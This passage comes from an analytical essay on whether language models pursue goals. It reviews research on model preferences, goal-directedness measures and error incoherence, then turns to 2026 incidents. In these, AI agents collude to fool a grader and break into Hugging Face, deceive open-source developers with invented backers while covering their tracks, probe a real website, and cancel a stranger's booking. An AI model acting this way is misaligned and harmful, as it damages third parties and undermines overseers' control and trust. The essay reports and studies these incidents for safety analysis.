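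Other researchers have questioned whether the answers fit one scale. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, cite a 2025 study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck that tested models on trade-offs specific to AI and found that most lacked a unified set of preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable utility function in dollars could reproduce models' average numerical judgements, and concludes that it could not. Those judgements concern preferences that a person has described to the model, so they bear on whether a model can apply a scale consistently, not on the model's own preferences.

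*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test than looking for cycles. The test arranges outcomes in seven-step ladders, each step better than the last, and has the model choose between each step and the same unrelated outcome. As the steps improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over the unrelated outcome. A model could rank every step of a ladder correctly and still fail this test.

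Newer models show the same consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in the models of 2024. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the original procedure with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 89% for every model and topic. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that some of the disturbing rankings reappeared, with the models valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

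### Whether stated preferences predict actions

When a model chooses between two imaginary outcomes, it gives up nothing and neither outcome happens. Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether such choices predict a model's other responses. They asked five leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs, and separately to rank 36 of them. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. In separate conversations, the models' donation advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

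The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The model with the strongest link between preference and score got 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. On harder tasks that required using software tools, preferences had no detectable effect, though these tests were too small to rule out a small effect.

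Zhou and Ackerman tested the same question on a larger scale. They asked models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's entry won. The prompt named either a cause the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which cause was attached. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked cause, leaving out ties.

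| Comparison | How often the first was better |
|---|---|
| Preferred cause against dispreferred cause | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred causes is no better than chance. The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, so they were capable of better work. But they wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

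This is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. A model that wanted its preferred cause to get the money should have written better for it, unless it didn't believe the promise. For an expected-utility maximiser, the benefit of extra effort is its credence that the sponsor will pay, times the extra chance of winning, times the difference in utility between the causes. If that credence is close to zero, it has little reason to try harder for any cause. The models wrote worse for harmful causes, so they weren't ignoring the prize altogether, but they may have been reacting to content their training taught them to avoid. A stronger test would show the models that winning entries do bring in money.

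Training models to be helpful could also explain the result. If a model has learned to do good work for whoever asks, its ranking of charities may have little effect on an essay it writes. The utilities fitted to its answers would then leave out the main influence on its behaviour in tasks. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they warn that preferences might influence behaviour in settings they didn't try.

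Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted preferences to models' decisions, which avoided the gap between answers and actions. They gave models medical cases and asked each model for the probability that the patient was ill and, separately, for a decision to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. From these they estimated how much weight the model gave to a missed illness relative to a false alarm. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm and deferring isn't an option, the model should diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. They also asked the models to state these weights. The table gives the share of decisions that the estimated and stated weights each predicted correctly.

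| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which made their decisions easy to fit. Even so, the models' stated priorities were a poor guide to what they did.

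When the prompt included a probability, the models became more decisive, and the utilities that best fitted their decisions changed. An expected-utility maximiser's utilities would have stayed the same, as they did in the umbrella example when the forecast changed. A utility function that described these models' decisions very well under one prompt could therefore be wrong under another.

### What consistent answers can show about goals

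A language model might rank outcomes without wanting any of them, just as an estate agent can rank houses by price without wanting to live in them. Its ranking could be a summary of how people value things, learned from their writing. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* by asking GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between the same pairs of life stories. The model's choices help to predict people's. If a model's answers are partly a forecast of human answers, they can be very consistent without the model having any goal of its own.

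A model that advises millions of people on donations could still move a lot of money towards the causes it ranks highly, even if it does not have that as a goal. Developers can look for this kind of bias with paired choices, as long as they also check the advice.

To count as evidence of a goal, a fitted utility function should also predict what the system does when the outcome depends on its actions and nobody has asked about its preferences. So far, the functions fitted to language models predict their answers and advice much better than they predict the models' effort. This is not reassuring about AGI, because a system could give inconsistent answers about its preferences and still pursue an assigned task with great persistence.

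## Experiments on how language-model agents pursue goals

An AI agent that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, or may not have used all the ability it had. A weak chess player who loses to a grandmaster might have tried just as hard to win. So researchers measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing some outcome explains a system's behaviour, have to separate it from ability. They also have to observe what systems do, since a language model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its effort.

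### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a stated utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximiser would always go towards the cheese, but real agents make mistakes. The observer therefore chooses a level of competence, β, and predicts

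P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is large, it almost always gets the cheese. The best prediction for this mouse is 80%, which comes from setting β to ln 2. The observer scores the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

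MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The agent scored lower the more often it moved at random. Its score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, although it still behaved optimally. This is because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent, the score stayed high even with the larger goal, because the agent kept heading for the nearest part of it.

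The score depends on what the utility function can be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, for the reason Shah gave. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed it is towards that text.

The measure also doesn't separate goals from ability. A mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but has poor eyesight might succeed 80% of the time. A mouse with perfect eyesight that isn't always hungry might succeed equally often, and both would score 0.19.

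### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to take ability into account. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

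Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring blocks might reach 16 cm at most, and would then score 1 for the same towers.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made mistakes of the same size when choosing between blocks.

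In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first in a written plan and then by moving the blocks. To make the building harder, the researchers replaced a fifth of the models' actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

The experiments tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Three of its readings were above the maximum block height of 10 cm. Averaging 25 readings would have reduced the typical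 error for a 10 cm block from 1 cm to 0.2 cm.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, and this order roughly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the test measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it could have built.

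A low score could also mean that a model had goals besides the one in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. An agent that preferred to take fewer measurements could stop early and still maximise its expected utility. The test measures only how hard a model works towards the goal it was given, so it can't distinguish a weak maximiser from a strong one with other priorities. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because these often invented the results of their actions.

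### Looking inside a model at work

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Someone who walks to a station without knowing it has closed is still trying to catch a train. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by comparing a model's moves in a maze with its internal picture of the maze.

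In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was given a complete map in text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. On average, 97% of the model's steps were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes should have affected the results if the model merely tended to head in one direction.

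The researchers then put a locked door in the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. An agent that cared only about reaching the goal quickly would have ignored a key that was out of its way.

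To find how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average but was worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the reconstructed one. They concluded that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

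This figure should be treated with some caution because a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. If the goal is diagonally ahead on an open floor, for example, two of the four directions are equally good. In the densest mazes, where there is usually only one good direction, the figure fell to 37%. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, at 87% against 82.5% for the reconstructed maps.

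Arghal and colleagues used another probe to look for plans in the model's internal activity. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% by chance. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance, so the activity contained some information about later steps. But when the researchers altered that activity, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They found information about the goal and the plan but did not show exactly how the model used it.

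Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger evidence of cause and effect in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes computer code. They gave it lists of small jobs, such as checking for palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads (the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier text) whose output represented the next job. When they copied this output from a run in one programming language into a run in another, the model usually did the same job in the new language. The success rate reached 96%, depending on where they took the output from. The two languages need different code, so the copied output was closer to an instruction such as "check for palindromes" than to a list of symbols.

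They also made a wider set of 250 heads read another list of jobs in place of the original. The model then switched to the corresponding job on the new list about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model repeatedly rereads its instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out what is left to do, rather than keeping its goal in mind as it writes. If so, it is very easy to retarget, like Flint's robot and unlike Omohundro's machine, which protects a written-out utility function.

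This is good evidence that a language model can represent a goal separately from the means of achieving it. However, the goals came from the prompt, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training had given the model goals of its own. Models of this size could also vary their means, but they didn't reliably keep pursuing the goal when they met unexpected obstacles.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

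The usual warning about AGI concerns a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in this way or just make a different mistake each time. They ran a model on the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual outputs and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

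error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the target is 0 and we run a model twice.

| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but one always makes the same mistake and the other's mistakes cancel out. The third model is more accurate than the first but less consistent. A model can therefore become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

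The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability of each answer.

| Test | What the model had to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer questions on science and general knowledge | The correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software problems | Code that passes every test |
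| Model-written evaluations | Answer questions about safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |

Safety questions without fixed options had no single correct answer to compare with, so the researchers measured only how much the model's answers varied.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across these tests, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4, for example, kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected. The results for safety questions were noisier, and Hägele and colleagues plotted only the multiple-choice sets that showed a clear trend.

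Questions that need more reasoning are often harder, which could explain the result. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question or software problem into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so the link between long attempts and incoherence doesn't mean that longer reasoning causes it. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is going back and forth between answers.

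The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but stayed about as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Tests on the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families mostly gave similar results, except that Llama 3's errors didn't become more incoherent on the hardest questions.

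Averaging several answers made the models more coherent. With o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed about the same. An agent can average its answers to exam questions, but it can't average the effects of actions such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but as the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. In this test, however, each network always chose its most likely output, so the variation came from different starting points, not from repeated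 runs. A network could therefore count as incoherent even if it made the same mistake every time it started in the same place.

Their other evidence was a small survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. Four people made a list of 60 entities, made up of AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

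Only 11 people did the ranking, and they were judging reputations. It is also easier to name a single goal for something that does very little. A government may seem less coherent than a mosquito, but it would have far more ways to find and drain a pond. The survey suggests that people don't see intelligent things as simple maximisers, which is some evidence against expecting an AGI to look like one. It is much weaker evidence about how well an AGI would pursue any particular goal.

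### Whether a consistent wrong goal is less likely

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that greater intelligence automatically makes behaviour more coherent, but the prediction about wrong goals is harder to support.

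An agent can pursue the same goal in different ways, which makes its coherence hard to measure. Suppose the target is 0, outputs can range from −4 to 4, and an agent wants to be as far from the target as possible. It might choose 4 on one run and −4 on the next. It achieves its goal perfectly both times, yet its error-incoherence is 1. An agent that wanted a software project to fail might delete a file one day and introduce a bug the next, so whether it looked coherent would depend on what we recorded.

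In the software test, each run either passes or fails a particular test. If a model passes with probability q, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q × (1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of q, so for a single test the measure is just the pass rate. A model that fails every time scores 0, even if it writes different code on each attempt. If it fails one time in ten, it scores 0.9, even if it makes the same mistake whenever it fails.

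The measure also compares separate runs, so it doesn't capture how coherent an agent is within one. An agent might pick a stranger at random each morning and spend the day trying to send them its employer's money, trying another way if the bank blocks a transfer. Its outcomes over 30 days would vary a lot, even though it tried persistently to steal the money each day. Thirty runs may also miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that it won't happen in 30.

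Most of the tasks also gave the models no wrong goal to pursue. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably misunderstood the chemistry. Hägele and colleagues accept that what their tasks rewarded probably differed little from what people wanted. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. For example, a system for maximising clicks would pursue clicks more reliably as it improved.

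In these tests, both bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistent error) were higher on the science questions that needed more reasoning, but variance rose faster. The share of errors that are inconsistent can therefore grow even while consistent errors also increase.

The researchers offer two further reasons to expect incoherence. The first is that systems which optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. But developers don't pick systems at random. The second is that small mistakes accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, and many actions in the world can't be undone. This is a better argument, although an agent can often correct a mistake without undoing it, as a driver does after a wrong turn. AI agents' ability to do this is likely to change as they improve, and the main models in the study all date from 2025.

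### Whether the observer decides

All these measures require someone to choose a goal, a set of outcomes and a way to record them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that they therefore describe only how well a model fits the system. For example, a mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run fits all of these goals.

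Some of the paper's examples show that a measure can fail to detect an agent's efforts. A mouse that searches frantically for cheese in a grid that has none scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. In another example, two mice are competing and one turns away from the cheese. The other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse requires knowing what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

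We can settle some of these questions by changing the situation, as the causal test of agency does. For example, if the mouse ignores the cheese after we feed it, it probably just wanted to stop being hungry. We will never rule out every possible goal, but we may not need to, since we can keep a mouse out of the kitchen without knowing which cheese it prefers.

The paper's objection to looking inside a system rests partly on an experiment in which researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifier did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

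The experiment shows that a goal can be hard to recognise by comparing the weights of separate networks. But Sen Sharma and colleagues studied one network's activity while it was working, and they could change what it did next by changing that activity. Even if comparing many networks reveals little, it may still be possible to find what controls a particular behaviour in one of them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents. Such simulations would help with the competing mice, but researchers would still have to decide which behaviour to look for and when to call it persistent. The paper also accepts that existing measures can be useful if people are open about their assumptions.

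Its main point is right in that no single number can measure every aspect of how goal-directed a system is. But once people have chosen what to measure, the result is a fact about the system, as when the town tested whether it faced a commander or a flood. For example, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17 of 100 runs, even if people disagree about whether it really wanted the key.

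## What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

An agent that picks up a useless key in a maze does no harm, but in 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers, tried to deceive a software developer and cancelled a stranger's gym booking, all without being told to. The agents had far more options than they would have in a maze, though these incidents were not controlled experiments.

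There are at least three ways to explain such an act. The agent may have malfunctioned, so that the act served no end. It may have had something like a human motive, such as spite or loyalty. Or it may have reasoned that the act would help it complete its task. These explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | When the act recurs | What the agent does at an obstacle | What reasons it writes down |
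|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | At random, or whenever the same fault occurs | Stops, or repeats the same step | None, or ones unrelated to the act |
| Human-like motive | Whenever the motive applies, even if the task gains nothing | Finds another way to satisfy the motive | Ones that mention the motive |
| Reasoning towards a task goal | Mostly when permitted methods fail | Tries another method, and drops any that stop looking useful | Ones that connect the act to the task |

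The explanations can overlap. For example, an agent might reason carefully about how to help its friends, or a training fault might have given it the wrong goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must retrieve a secret string from a program by using one particular weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

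METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasons. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

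Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They spent days looking for a way to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the strings straight away and got full marks.

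These agents worked hard to get around an obstacle that they wrongly believed was part of the test, whereas a flood responds only to walls that exist. We would expect this behaviour if the agents chose actions for their predicted effects, and it is difficult to explain as a malfunction that served no purpose.

METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Many gave more than one.

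| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

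For about 60 of them, the main reason was to learn about the grader. Credentials are a typical instrumental goal, since they could help with almost any of the tasks. None of the reasons involved hostility towards Hugging Face. In July, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. A third, which was probably involved in the attack itself, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because the email would be manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it".

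### Agents that gave up their own task

One of the investigators wrote a post about the attack for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information had become useful ways to do so. This explanation fits most of what METR found. However, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run so that others could learn from the result, which an agent that cared only about passing its own test would not do.

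Loyalty to other agents is therefore the best candidate for a human-like motive. One agent described helping its peers as altruistic. Another promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to put it off. After a third agent pressed it to keep its word, it wrote that its gut was against the idea but fairness was in favour, and it appears to have agreed.

But the sacrifice may have been small. Many of the volunteers had already seen the secret string and believed the grader would fail them for that alone. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain three. It should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/150 of its own.

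Training is another possible explanation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in some situations, so some volunteers may have treated a request from another agent as an instruction. One volunteer wrote that it should "obey collective".

Other agents decided against taking the risk. One was planning an experiment on the grader near the end of its own task. It dropped the idea after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its own result might be over 20%. Although this looks like the work of an explicit maximiser, the agent seems to have made rough estimates as it went along, much as a person might, rather than looking up stored probabilities. A few lines earlier, it had put the same risk at over 10%.

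### The British test runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a smaller case with a clearer count of how often agents misbehaved. The institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, with 19 such actions in all.

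| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to complete its task.

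Agents did this partly because the task was difficult. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes went beyond it even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The other 112 runs contained no unsanctioned action. Whether this counts against the idea that these agents were maximisers depends on how much weight they gave to following the rules. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to solving the challenge. Breaking the rules would raise its chance of success from 90% to 92% if it is doing well, and from 5% to 25% if it is stuck.

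| Cost the agent attaches to breaking the rules | When it is doing well | When it is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Breaks them | Breaks them |
| 0.1 | Keeps them | Breaks them |
| 0.3 | Keeps them | Keeps them |

The 112 clean runs are evidence against the top-row agent, which cares only about solving the challenge, unless it didn't think of breaking the rules or didn't expect that to help. They are compatible with the middle-row agent if it rarely got stuck. So a maximiser could break the rules in 8% of runs, but nobody could have predicted that figure without knowing how much utility it loses by breaking them. Some of the variation may also be the error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured.

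The difference between models suggests that a difficult task alone is not enough to produce this behaviour. Mythos 5 may have been less inclined to follow the rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, more persistent, or better at finding ways to break them. We can't tell which from the counts, and we can't conclude that the other five models were safer than Sol. If each of their runs had the same 1 in 35 chance of unsanctioned action, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

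Whether an agent misbehaves also depends on its circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in only one of AISI's runs, but dozens of agents running on it appear to have joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those agents had impossible tasks and could see others taking part.

### Incidents reported from October to December

An experiment in October tested more directly how agents respond to obstacles. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up.

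About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for confidential information. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and found the real one again. When they lost direct access to it, they looked for other routes. In William James's comparison, this resembles Romeo, who finds a way around the wall between him and Juliet, rather than iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that blocks them from a magnet. But the agents' persistence came at least partly from their instructions, so it doesn't show that they had a lasting goal of their own. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

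Another incident looks more like a malfunction. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after its context, the text it works from, was reset, and it never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read, but was not sure. Someone who saw only the scripts might have thought the agent wanted to spy on people.

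Some incidents are hard to classify. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Getting the data for free probably helped with a task. The false tip could fit any of the three explanations, depending on what the agent was trying to do.

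Similar things have happened outside tests. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. It replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place while testing what it could do. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned acts by AI agents "genie behavior". The term fits this case because the agent moved the developer up the list in a way he hadn't asked for.

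### How much the records can show

People report incidents because they are striking, so a collection of reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. ITWeb reports that a more systematic search by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly, or about 0.4%. Users may be more likely to share a conversation in which something went wrong, however. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing attention probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

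METR's sample has a similar limitation. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the main message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. But most agents on the board had found it while looking for ways to cheat, and the agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers' decisions were not independent. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would have had only about a 2% chance of accounting for at least nine of their ten bad runs. Because some runs affected others, the evidence that the models differ is weaker than that.

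An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its action, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. People and AI systems summarising thousands of pages of reasoning can easily see intentions that aren't there, as some researchers did with Washoe's signs.

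It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were affecting real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's conclusion that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, was probably real. The agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. If so, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person.

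Companies often leave out the details that would help answer these questions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's review of 59 public incidents. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

### Looking for a utility function

The best evidence that the agents reasoned towards a task goal is how they handled obstacles. They changed methods when one failed, weighed risks against benefits, and moved to whichever project looked most promising. One agent that had coordinated much of the work on the message board seemed to lose interest in the Hugging Face attack when it found no connection to the program it had to exploit, though its run ended soon afterwards. We can't infer from this what the agents valued, because each obvious candidate fits only some of their behaviour.

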